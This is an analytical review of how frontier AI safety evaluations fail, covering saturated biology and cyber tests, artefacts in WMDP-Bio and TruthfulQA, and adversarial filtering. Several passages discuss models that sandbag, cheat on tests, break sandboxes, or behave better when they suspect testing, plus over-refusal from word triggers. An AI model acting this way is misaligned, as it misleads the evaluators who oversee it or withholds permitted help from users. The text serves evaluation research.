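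OpenAI supports this by reporting that gains on the professional version predicted gains on other held-out tests much better. That is a sensible way to choose between two benchmarks, but OpenAI hasn't shown what the highest attainable score on the older test is. Its models may have stopped improving at what that test measures, rather than reached its ceiling. For a health test, that possibility is worth checking before developers stop looking at the score.

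### How a low score rules out a danger

A rule-out test assumes that anyone who can do a dangerous task can also do some easier task. If that is true and the model can't do the easier task, it can't do the dangerous one either. Success on the easier task doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous one, because it may still lack something else that the dangerous task requires.

OpenAI's biology tests follow this pattern. The company's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI assumes a main bottleneck for novices is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that written protocols leave out, and it tests models on this with four sets of questions. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the thresholds on three of the four, so OpenAI treats it as High and applies stronger safeguards. The result doesn't prove that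 the model could guide a novice through the work.

The next level, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI assumes that designing a novel pathogen is an important bottleneck. Sol scored below the thresholds on both tests that OpenAI counted, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The card's overview lists three tests for this level, although its conclusion refers to two. With so few tests, OpenAI's judgement depends heavily on whether they capture the bottleneck.

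To see how such a test loses its value, suppose one in five new models is dangerous and dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, either result is informative. A pass becomes less informative as harmless models improve at the easier task. By the last row, the test has no value, and a pass leaves the developer's estimate at its initial 20%.

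In the middle row, failing the test is still good evidence that a model is safe, so the test remains useful for smaller models long after the best ones have passed it.

An artefact that raises the score creates false confidence in a refusal test but a false alarm in a rule-out test, where anything that lowers the score creates false confidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, extra training or different software around the model could improve the results. It therefore runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest, the setting most ChatGPT users get.

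Strict grading can lower a score too. One of OpenAI's High tests has 350 virology questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, would score 66% on questions with four statements and 35% on questions with ten. Strict grading helps separate strong models, but it makes a low score less reassuring because a model can get one while judging most statements correctly.

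### Cybersecurity benchmarks

By early 2026, Anthropic could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in cybersecurity, according to a company statement quoted in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. Opus 4.6 had solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and 66% of CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software.

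Cybench counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve 96% of such tasks. Counting single attempts could recover some of the lost separation between models. CyberGym already counted single attempts, and a third of its tasks were still unsolved. Calling it saturated makes sense only if many of those tasks are faulty or the score was already too high to provide any assurance. The second reading fits a test meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, which stops providing assurance when models cross a threshold of concern, often well before they reach the maximum score.

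Anthropic's later cards use other tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and bug-finding in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on nearly all of its cyber evaluations, so these tests could still distinguish between strong models. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, then matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card.

In November, Anthropic published results on CVE Rediscovery, which asks models to find 1,829 previously reported vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The gap is about seven standard errors, so the benchmark can still clearly distinguish models, but another improvement of the same size would raise the top score to about 98%. The training data may also include descriptions of these vulnerabilities, which could inflate the scores.

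Searching for unknown bugs avoids that problem. Help Net Security reports that, according to a Mozilla engineer, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs in Firefox as Mythos 5.1. This measure has no fixed ceiling, but it gets harder over time because Mozilla fixes the bugs each model finds, leaving fewer and subtler ones for the next. The doubling may therefore understate the improvement. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic on this, so it is not an independent evaluator.

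Finding bugs is also only part of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its Critical level for cyber capability because Sol and the smaller Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. That evidence ruled out the capability for only one generation of models, and eight weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

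Cyber ranges test the whole sequence of an attack in a simulated network, where an agent has to break in, move between machines and reach a goal. The UK AI Security Institute, one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, evaluates models on such ranges. Counting the steps a model completes avoids the floor effect of all-or-nothing scoring and gives earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. A range without active defenders has a ceiling effect, because completing it doesn't show that the model would get through an actively defended network.

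### The end of METR's task range

Evaluators also use METR's 50% time horizon to judge whether a model could work alone long enough to cause serious harm. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of those tasks are that long, too few to reliably distinguish models with very different success rates. A model that could do half of such tasks would have a 50% chance of passing at least three of the five, and one that could do 80% would have a 26% chance of passing three or fewer.

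A result at the upper end of a test's range can still show that a model is at least that capable. But it can't rule out that the model could complete a 100-hour task, and a safety evaluator needs to know whether it could. Uncertainty about how to count cheating further widens the range of possible estimates, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive because timing three skilled people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of their work. If models' time horizons double every few months, the new tasks may not stay useful for much longer than they took to prepare.

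### Expert trials in biology

When questions with fixed answers no longer rule out a capability, developers can watch experts work with the model. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic argues in the model's card that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

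Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes passages from the Mythos 5.2 card that describe one such trial in more detail. Teams used the model on a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders rated their reports. No report from any trial so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often overestimated how new a minor variation was and cited literature with only a shallow connection to the problem, which a multiple-choice test would be unlikely to reveal.

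Other results from the same trial are less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. These samples are small, and the 95% interval for 13 of 16 runs from about 57% to 93%. A randomised comparison with teams that had no access to the model would be stronger evidence than these estimates and opinions.

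The low feasibility scores and the large time savings can both be accurate if the model speeds up nearly everything except the judgement needed for a workable plan. Ruling out CB-2 then depends on that one bottleneck. This is a narrower basis than failure at most of the work would be, and a later model or a better-organised team might remove the bottleneck.

### The dispute over overall judgement

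To assess automated AI research, Anthropic checks whether its models have doubled the pace of its own development. In its September card, it reports no sustained doubling attributable to AI and describes Opus 5.5 as far from able to replace its researchers and engineers. This measures the outcome of concern more directly than a benchmark does, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the models.

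Mowshowitz had complained that the autonomy tests in the Opus 5 card were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" instead. He objects to the decision on Mythos 5.2 by citing METR's estimate, made days earlier, that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He argues that nobody can confidently claim to be below a factor of 2 with an estimate like that.

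He has a point about confidence, since 1.9 is close to the threshold and the upper estimate is well above it. However, METR's figure is for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. If the internal model is stronger, its acceleration could be near 2 while Mythos 5.2's is lower. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that Mythos 5.2 is safely below the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model crossed it.

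The case for overall judgement is that any single test can be wrong in either direction. A fixed rule based on the virology questions would class a model as dangerous because it has knowledge that isn't enough to make a weapon, while one based on a badly run test would clear a model that someone else could get to do much more. Experts who look at many results, including how a model fails, can allow for such errors. Even Mowshowitz thinks the process leads to good decisions most of the time, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2.

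For biology, he asks for a statement of what higher number would have changed the decision. This could be combined with expert judgement. For example, Anthropic could announce that a feasibility score of 6 from any team would trigger the next level of safeguards unless it published reasons not to apply them. Without such a commitment, each new model can be modestly more capable than the last without any single increase seeming large enough to matter.

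Some safety assessments rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) bases its overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond the company's most capable one, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) similarly compares that model with Fable 5. This reasoning is sound if the stronger model is acceptable and the tests can show that the new one is no more capable. Saturated tests can't show this, so the comparison has to rely on harder tests or on the expert judgement it was supposed to simplify.

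## Dataset artefacts in safety tests

A safety test can be far from saturated and still lead to a wrong conclusion if patterns in its items affect the score. The answer options may contain clues, harmful requests may be full of alarming words, or a conversation may show signs of being a test. Such a pattern can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the test is meant to measure.

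### The longest answer in WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Researchers use it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a low score counts as the safe result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether removing this material from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text from which they had removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178.

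They also checked how well a test-taker could do on WMDP without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they gave three other models only the answer options, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end three months before WMDP became public, so it probably didn't get its score by memorising the questions.

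All three models chose the right answer to 405 of the questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and named the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The published scores imply that the three models got 27% to 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone. These scores are close to chance mainly because the researchers used the same models to choose which questions to remove. Questions that only two of the three models answered correctly also stayed in the set, so some clues probably remain.

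| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strong filter lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on the full benchmark and 8.5 points on the robust subset. The unfiltered model also scored closer to chance on the robust subset, so the smaller drop there does not mean that a third of the effect was an artefact. The filter removed 46% of the model's accuracy above guessing on the full benchmark and 47% on the robust subset. The clues therefore raised the scores but hardly changed the filter's relative effect.

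The strong filter had its largest effect, 24 points, on the 405 removed questions. If the unfiltered model had answered these by a simple rule, such as picking the longest answer, filtering out the biology texts should have had little effect. Many of these questions therefore probably test knowledge as well. In one, about what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses, the right answer is the longest, but someone who knows the subject might also recognise it without seeing the question. The robust subset therefore has fewer artefacts than the full benchmark but is also harder.

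The choice of questions also affected the comparison between the two filters. The weak filter used a classifier in the last phase of training to restore some documents that the word list had flagged. It did slightly worse than the strong filter on the full benchmark and slightly better on the robust subset. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors. The published figures for the strong filter are also slightly inconsistent, because its scores on the two subsets average 39.3% instead of 39.9%. These scores are not precise enough to show which filter removed more knowledge.

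O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without letting them compare the options. For 1,076 suitable questions, they measured the length-adjusted probability that a model assigned to each answer separately and treated the most probable one as the model's choice. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing. The filtered model's remaining ten points above chance on the robust subset may therefore come from comparing options. But the unfiltered model also did worse in this format, so the format may miss some real knowledge.

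A filtered model could also score lower because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them remained.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting this to suppress hazardous knowledge further. Scores often rose instead, even though false statements shouldn't teach a model correct facts. The researchers speculate that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped the models use clues in the questions.

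Clues in WMDP-Bio make a model look more dangerous than it is, and they can make a safeguard look less complete than it is. Overestimating the danger is a less serious mistake than clearing a dangerous model, but it can lead a developer to add restrictions that the model doesn't need, and it could lead researchers to abandon a safeguard that works.

### TruthfulQA and answers that begin with "No"

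TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It was designed for free-form answers, with several versions of each false answer to help with grading. A multiple-choice version reuses these as wrong options alongside one correct option. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three options say in different words that it is about drugs, and the fourth says it is about children losing their innocence. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker who knows nothing about the song can find the answer by picking the odd one out.

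Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 how well such tricks worked. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reported that even a small classifier came close to the best models' accuracy without seeing the questions.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They chose the wrong answers by hand and matched them to the correct ones in length and format where possible. They also argued that earlier results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set. They reasoned that capable models should have scored higher with the original set if its extra options had been giving away the answer.

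This argument is weak because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If picking the odd one out raised its success on the unknown questions from 20% to 45%, it would score 78% with five options, still below 80%. Models could therefore have relied considerably on the trick and still scored higher on the new version. The creators' other finding, that models performed similarly on both versions, is better evidence that the trick had not determined which models scored higher than others.

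The new version also contains clues to the correct answers. A small model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned scored 83% on it without seeing the questions. Some of that score probably reflects knowledge, since many of the answers are complete statements that can be judged without the question, such as "Yes, water can be turned into wine."

To isolate the effect of style, Namjoo and colleagues used six features that contain no facts about the world: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how often it repeats them. A simple statistical classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false when tested on pairs it had not been trained on. Removing the negation count reduced accuracy to 62.5%, the largest drop from removing any single feature.

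The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Choosing the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing at random when both or neither do, would score 59.5%. The pattern arises because the test is about misconceptions, and the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but object to treating the score as a general measure of truthfulness. A model that tended to contradict people would score higher than its truthfulness warranted.

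To find out whether trained classifiers use these cues, they built 131 new items in which the cues pointed to the wrong answer. The false answer might open with a negation, include a hedge or be longer, while the true one was a plain assertion. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA scored 26.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to follow the cues. Three of the other four classifiers listed on the project page also scored below 50%. The page lists only five of the nine classifiers, those that improved significantly after training on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, so the other four may have relied less on the cues.

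Namjoo and colleagues also compared how 14 open language models ranked on all 790 pairs and on the 476 that remained after cleaning. The rank correlation was 0.915. This suggests that style did not determine the ranking, although some of the agreement is automatic because the 476 pairs are among the 790.

The same six features were even more predictive in two tests of hallucination, which is when a model invents information. They separated accurate from hallucinated answers with an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical test, compared with 0.715 on TruthfulQA. In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a detector could do very well just by flagging long answers. Another benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 of these examples, so it has the same problem. On MedHallu, length alone gave an AUC of 0.710.

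Answer patterns in safety tests can make a model look more truthful, or a hallucination detector look more reliable, than it is.

### Alarming words and refusals

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of them paired with refusals. The model may learn to react to certain words instead of recognising harmful intent, and might then refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench test for this suspected shortcut with harmless requests that it would lead the model to refuse. HANS similarly tests language inference models on examples where suspected shortcuts give the wrong answer.

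Even ordinary words can become associated with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests from a training set to remove the harmful intent but keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The researchers kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o answered. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these in three steps, each producing a version less similar to the original.

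Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had already had most of its refusal training removed. In one run, the model was trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals. In another, those examples had a weight of 20%, and ordinary requests with helpful answers had a weight of 80%. The table shows how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | 20% refusals, 80% ordinary |
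|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The "refusals only" column is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse everything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful originals. This fits with the model having learned to react to the harmless parts. But the loosest paraphrases are also shorter and vaguer, so similarity is not the only thing that changed.

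Xue and colleagues also looked at the internal activations of a Llama 2 model trained in a related way. The ordinary requests it refused had activations closer to those of the rewritten requests than the ordinary requests it answered did. This is a correlation, but it supports the same explanation.

Their tests on other benchmarks suggest that wording was only part of the problem. The ordinary requests in the training mix usually came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After this training, the Llama 3 model refused 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard requests, up from 16.8%. It also refused 95.8% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, which contain nothing alarming. The model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything that didn't resemble an Alpaca instruction.

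When the researchers replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, refusals fell to 1.0% on GSM8K and 59.2% on OR-Bench's hard set. The model still complied with no more than 8% of requests on three harmful-request benchmarks. Training examples that share wording but differ in intent therefore helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although it still refused OR-Bench's hard requests more than three times as often as before any of this training.

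These rates are only approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal. The experiments used fairly small, older models, most of them with their original refusal training removed. The results show how a model can acquire these associations, but not how common the associations are in current commercial models.

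*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that widely used sets of harmful requests contain far more openly alarming language than real misuse is likely to. A model that relies on such language to recognise harmful requests will therefore do better on these tests than in real use. Suppose a model refuses every request that contains an alarming word and no others. If 95% of the harmful requests in a test contain such a word but only half of real ones do, the model will refuse 95% of harmful requests in the test and 50% in real use.

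A refusal test tends to overstate the safety of a model that reacts to alarming words. An over-refusal test can reveal the problem, because such a model will also refuse many harmless requests that contain those words.

The classifiers that filter or grade models' responses can have a related flaw. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that, in two widely used training sets for these classifiers, responses with refusal wording were nearly always labelled "unharmful".

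### Telling a test from real use

In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a long text with an unrelated sentence hidden in it and asked a question about that sentence. The model suggested that the sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This was an early sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

When a language model can distinguish tests from real use, the cause is often a dataset artefact. Test items tend to be tidier than real requests, to have known right answers and to lack the informal phrasing and follow-up questions of someone with an actual problem. Image classifiers can identify which dataset a picture came from in much the same way. This matters for a safety test if the model behaves differently when it detects one.

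In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUC for telling the two apart was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

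Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was for a real task or an assessment. Its score for the transcript was the share of its answers that indicated a test. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best. However, the Anthropic comparison runs from its small Haiku model to its large Opus model, so size may explain part of the improvement.

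This test of evaluation awareness has artefacts too. About 76% of its test transcripts are chats and the rest show agents at work, while only 56% of the real transcripts are chats. A model that rated every chat as a test and every agent transcript as real would get an AUC of about 0.60. Opus 4.6's AUC of 0.89 is much higher, but 0.60 is a better baseline than the chance level of 0.50.

How natural a transcript seems also depends on which model is in it. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations from each of the six. All the judges found Claude's conversations more natural than those of GPT or Gemini models, and which model was being judged accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A dataset with many Claude conversations among its real examples would therefore make tests look easier to recognise than they are.

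In the same experiment, the judges' answers pointed to a test about half of the time, although all the conversations were real. On a subset of the study's benchmarks, three leading models gave average scores above 0.83, meaning that at least 83% of their answers pointed to a test. Given the result on real conversations, these scores partly reflect a general tendency to suspect a test, and so overstate how well the models recognise one.

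The wording of the question can also change the answer. On transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but chose it more than 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of real work. It is unclear which answer would affect how the model behaves.

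Asking the question may also suggest to a model that it is being tested. This doesn't affect AUC if it raises the scores for tests and real conversations equally, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may be unequal. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so while working on something else.

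### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test is no problem if it behaves the same way regardless. Let *h* be the share of tests that a model takes for tests and *f* the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let *t* be its rate of bad behaviour when it believes it is being tested, and *r* its rate when it believes the situation is real. The test then measures a rate of *ht* + (1 − *h*)*r*, while the rate in real use is *ft* + (1 − *f*)*r*. The difference is

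real rate − measured rate = (*h* − *f*)(*r* − *t*).

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. It would misbehave in 1.9% of tests but 8.2% of real conversations. The difference disappears if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test (*r* = *t*), or if it suspects a test equally often in tests and real conversations (*h* = *f*), even if it always suspects one.

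Experiments like Needham's and Li's are about *h* and *f*. To learn about *r* and *t*, researchers have to change what the model believes and observe its behaviour. One method is to find a pattern in the model's internal activations that accompanies awareness of being tested, then strengthen or suppress it. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 studies and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which found that this changed behaviour relevant to safety. *r* and *t* therefore seem to differ for those models. The size of the change is harder to interpret, because altering a model's activations may affect more than its belief about being tested.

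A simpler method is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal. In Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have recognised more tests, mentioned its suspicions more often, or both.

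A model's remarks about being tested are an unreliable measure of its awareness, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware. An evaluator also can't estimate *r* from the runs without such remarks alone, because the model may have silently recognised the test in some of them. This would make the difference between runs with and without remarks look too small. The two groups may also come from different scenarios, and the more obvious tests may tempt a model to misbehave more or less than the others do.

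Claude Mythos 5.2's low rate of sandbox-breaking is hard to interpret because the model often suspected it was being tested. Its rate in real use could be about the same or considerably higher. Rerunning the same scenarios with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed would help determine which.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias results in either direction, depending on the test and how the model responds. In a test of conduct, the model will look too safe if the suspicion makes it behave well, or too dangerous if it breaks rules because it thinks nothing is real. In a test meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, falsely reassures evaluators. A model may also use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which raises its score and can cause a false alarm.

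## What the proposed repairs achieve

Most repairs to benchmarks change the items. Builders filter out items that a classifier can solve, ask people to write items that fool a model, edit existing items, replace them regularly or keep them secret. Other repairs change how people use the scores, by putting many tests on one scale, reporting uncertainty or retiring tests that no longer distinguish between models.

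### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering targets dataset artefacts by removing whatever a trained classifier finds easy. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced it for multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right ending came from the video's own captions. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the researchers chose among them by repeating three steps:

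1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second group, replace wrong endings that the classifier recognised with others that it found more convincing.

The classifier combined four simple models, which used features such as an ending's length and its common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and no model in the study reached 60%.

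BERT soon scored 86.7%. In the follow-up paper *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also shuffled. The data still contained clues that the four simple models had been unable to detect. Rerunning the filter with BERT as the classifier left BERT's accuracy at about 75%, because the old language model's endings were too different from human ones to supply convincing replacements. Accuracy fell below 30% when a better language model, GPT, wrote the endings.

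HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write endings and BERT-Large to filter them. BERT-Large then scored 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%. In a separate test on the questions taken from how-to articles, BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base did the filtering. A stronger model can thus find clues that a weaker filter missed, as the high options-only scores on HellaSwag later confirmed.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a version of adversarial filtering that needs less computation and deletes whole items. In one WinoGrande item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to say who had less time to get ready for school. A twin item asks who had more. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items, discarded those items, and used the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. In each round,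 they trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random set of 10,000 items, and tested each classifier on the rest. They then deleted up to 500 items for which at least 75% of the predictions were correct, and stopped after a round that removed fewer than 500.

The deletions left 12,282 items. One deleted item was about a monkey that plays with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting. A model can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the toy that the monkey likes. Counting words would not reveal this pattern, because it depends on how the parts of the sentence fit together.

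Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the filter's effect by comparing items whose answer was the first option with items whose answer was the second. Filtering reduced the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting items at random left it at 2.51. This shows the filter did what it was designed to do, but the comparison used the same RoBERTa embeddings as the filter, so it can't detect clues that RoBERTa missed. Filtering also left about a third of the questions without their twins. Twins are a useful control because a model that ignores the word that differs between them gets only one of the two right.

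### Side effects of filtering

Bowman and Dahl argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that filtering out the items one model answers correctly favours models that differ from it, even if they are no better. A new model that makes as many errors as the filtering model, but on different items, will score higher because most of the items it fails have been removed. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, built around its older models' weaknesses, have a milder form of this problem. Filtering can also remove every item that tests a skill the filtering model has mastered, so the benchmark would not show if a later model lacked that skill.

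Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested adversarial filtering on four datasets, using each of 18 models as the filter. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered them. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when its own pretrained version was the filter, and none rose.

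When all the scores on a three-label task lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can change the ranking, so some instability is expected. Lucky guesses don't explain why models consistently did worse on the sets they were used to filter. HellaSwag is an apparent exception, because BERT-Large was used for the filtering and still came first. However, people later replaced wrong endings that seemed plausible, which raised BERT's accuracy and may have offset its disadvantage.

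Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and accuracy scores do not distinguish between these cases. The difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam had a similar weakness. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) lists nonsensical text among HellaSwag's faults.

The evidence for filtering is better when researchers use it to choose training data. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that models trained on an AFLite-filtered part of SNLI matched or outperformed models trained on all of it when tested on HANS and three other outside test sets. A training set can leave out easy items if the model still learns the task, but a test set has to cover the whole task.

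### Writing items that fool a model

People can look for a model's weaknesses directly. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, such as contradiction, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled a model. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other people checked the successful attempts, and only those that passed went into the test set. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

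The model became harder to fool, as verified errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 6.9% of third-round examples based on the same kind of Wikipedia passage. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after different training. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. Guessing would score 33% on the three ANLI test sets.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
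| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| The same four, hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |

The scores in the first row are below chance in rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa models. Training on ANLI raised scores considerably and did no harm on SNLI. But in those two rounds, a model that never saw the passages came within three points of one that did. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items are too hard for current models. The hypotheses also still contain clues, since a model given only the hypotheses scored 9 to 13 points above chance (last row). The scores in rounds 2 and 3 are therefore weak evidence that the full model used the passages.

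Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its results on the negation and word-overlap tests, which target two familiar shortcuts, hardly changed.

Later studies of question answering disagree about how much training on adversarial questions helps. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of outside tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) collected questions over 20 rounds. Ordinary questions were more useful at first, but their benefit levelled off, and adversarial questions written against a regularly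 updated model eventually became more useful. A few rounds may be too few, although this experiment used only a small set of passages.

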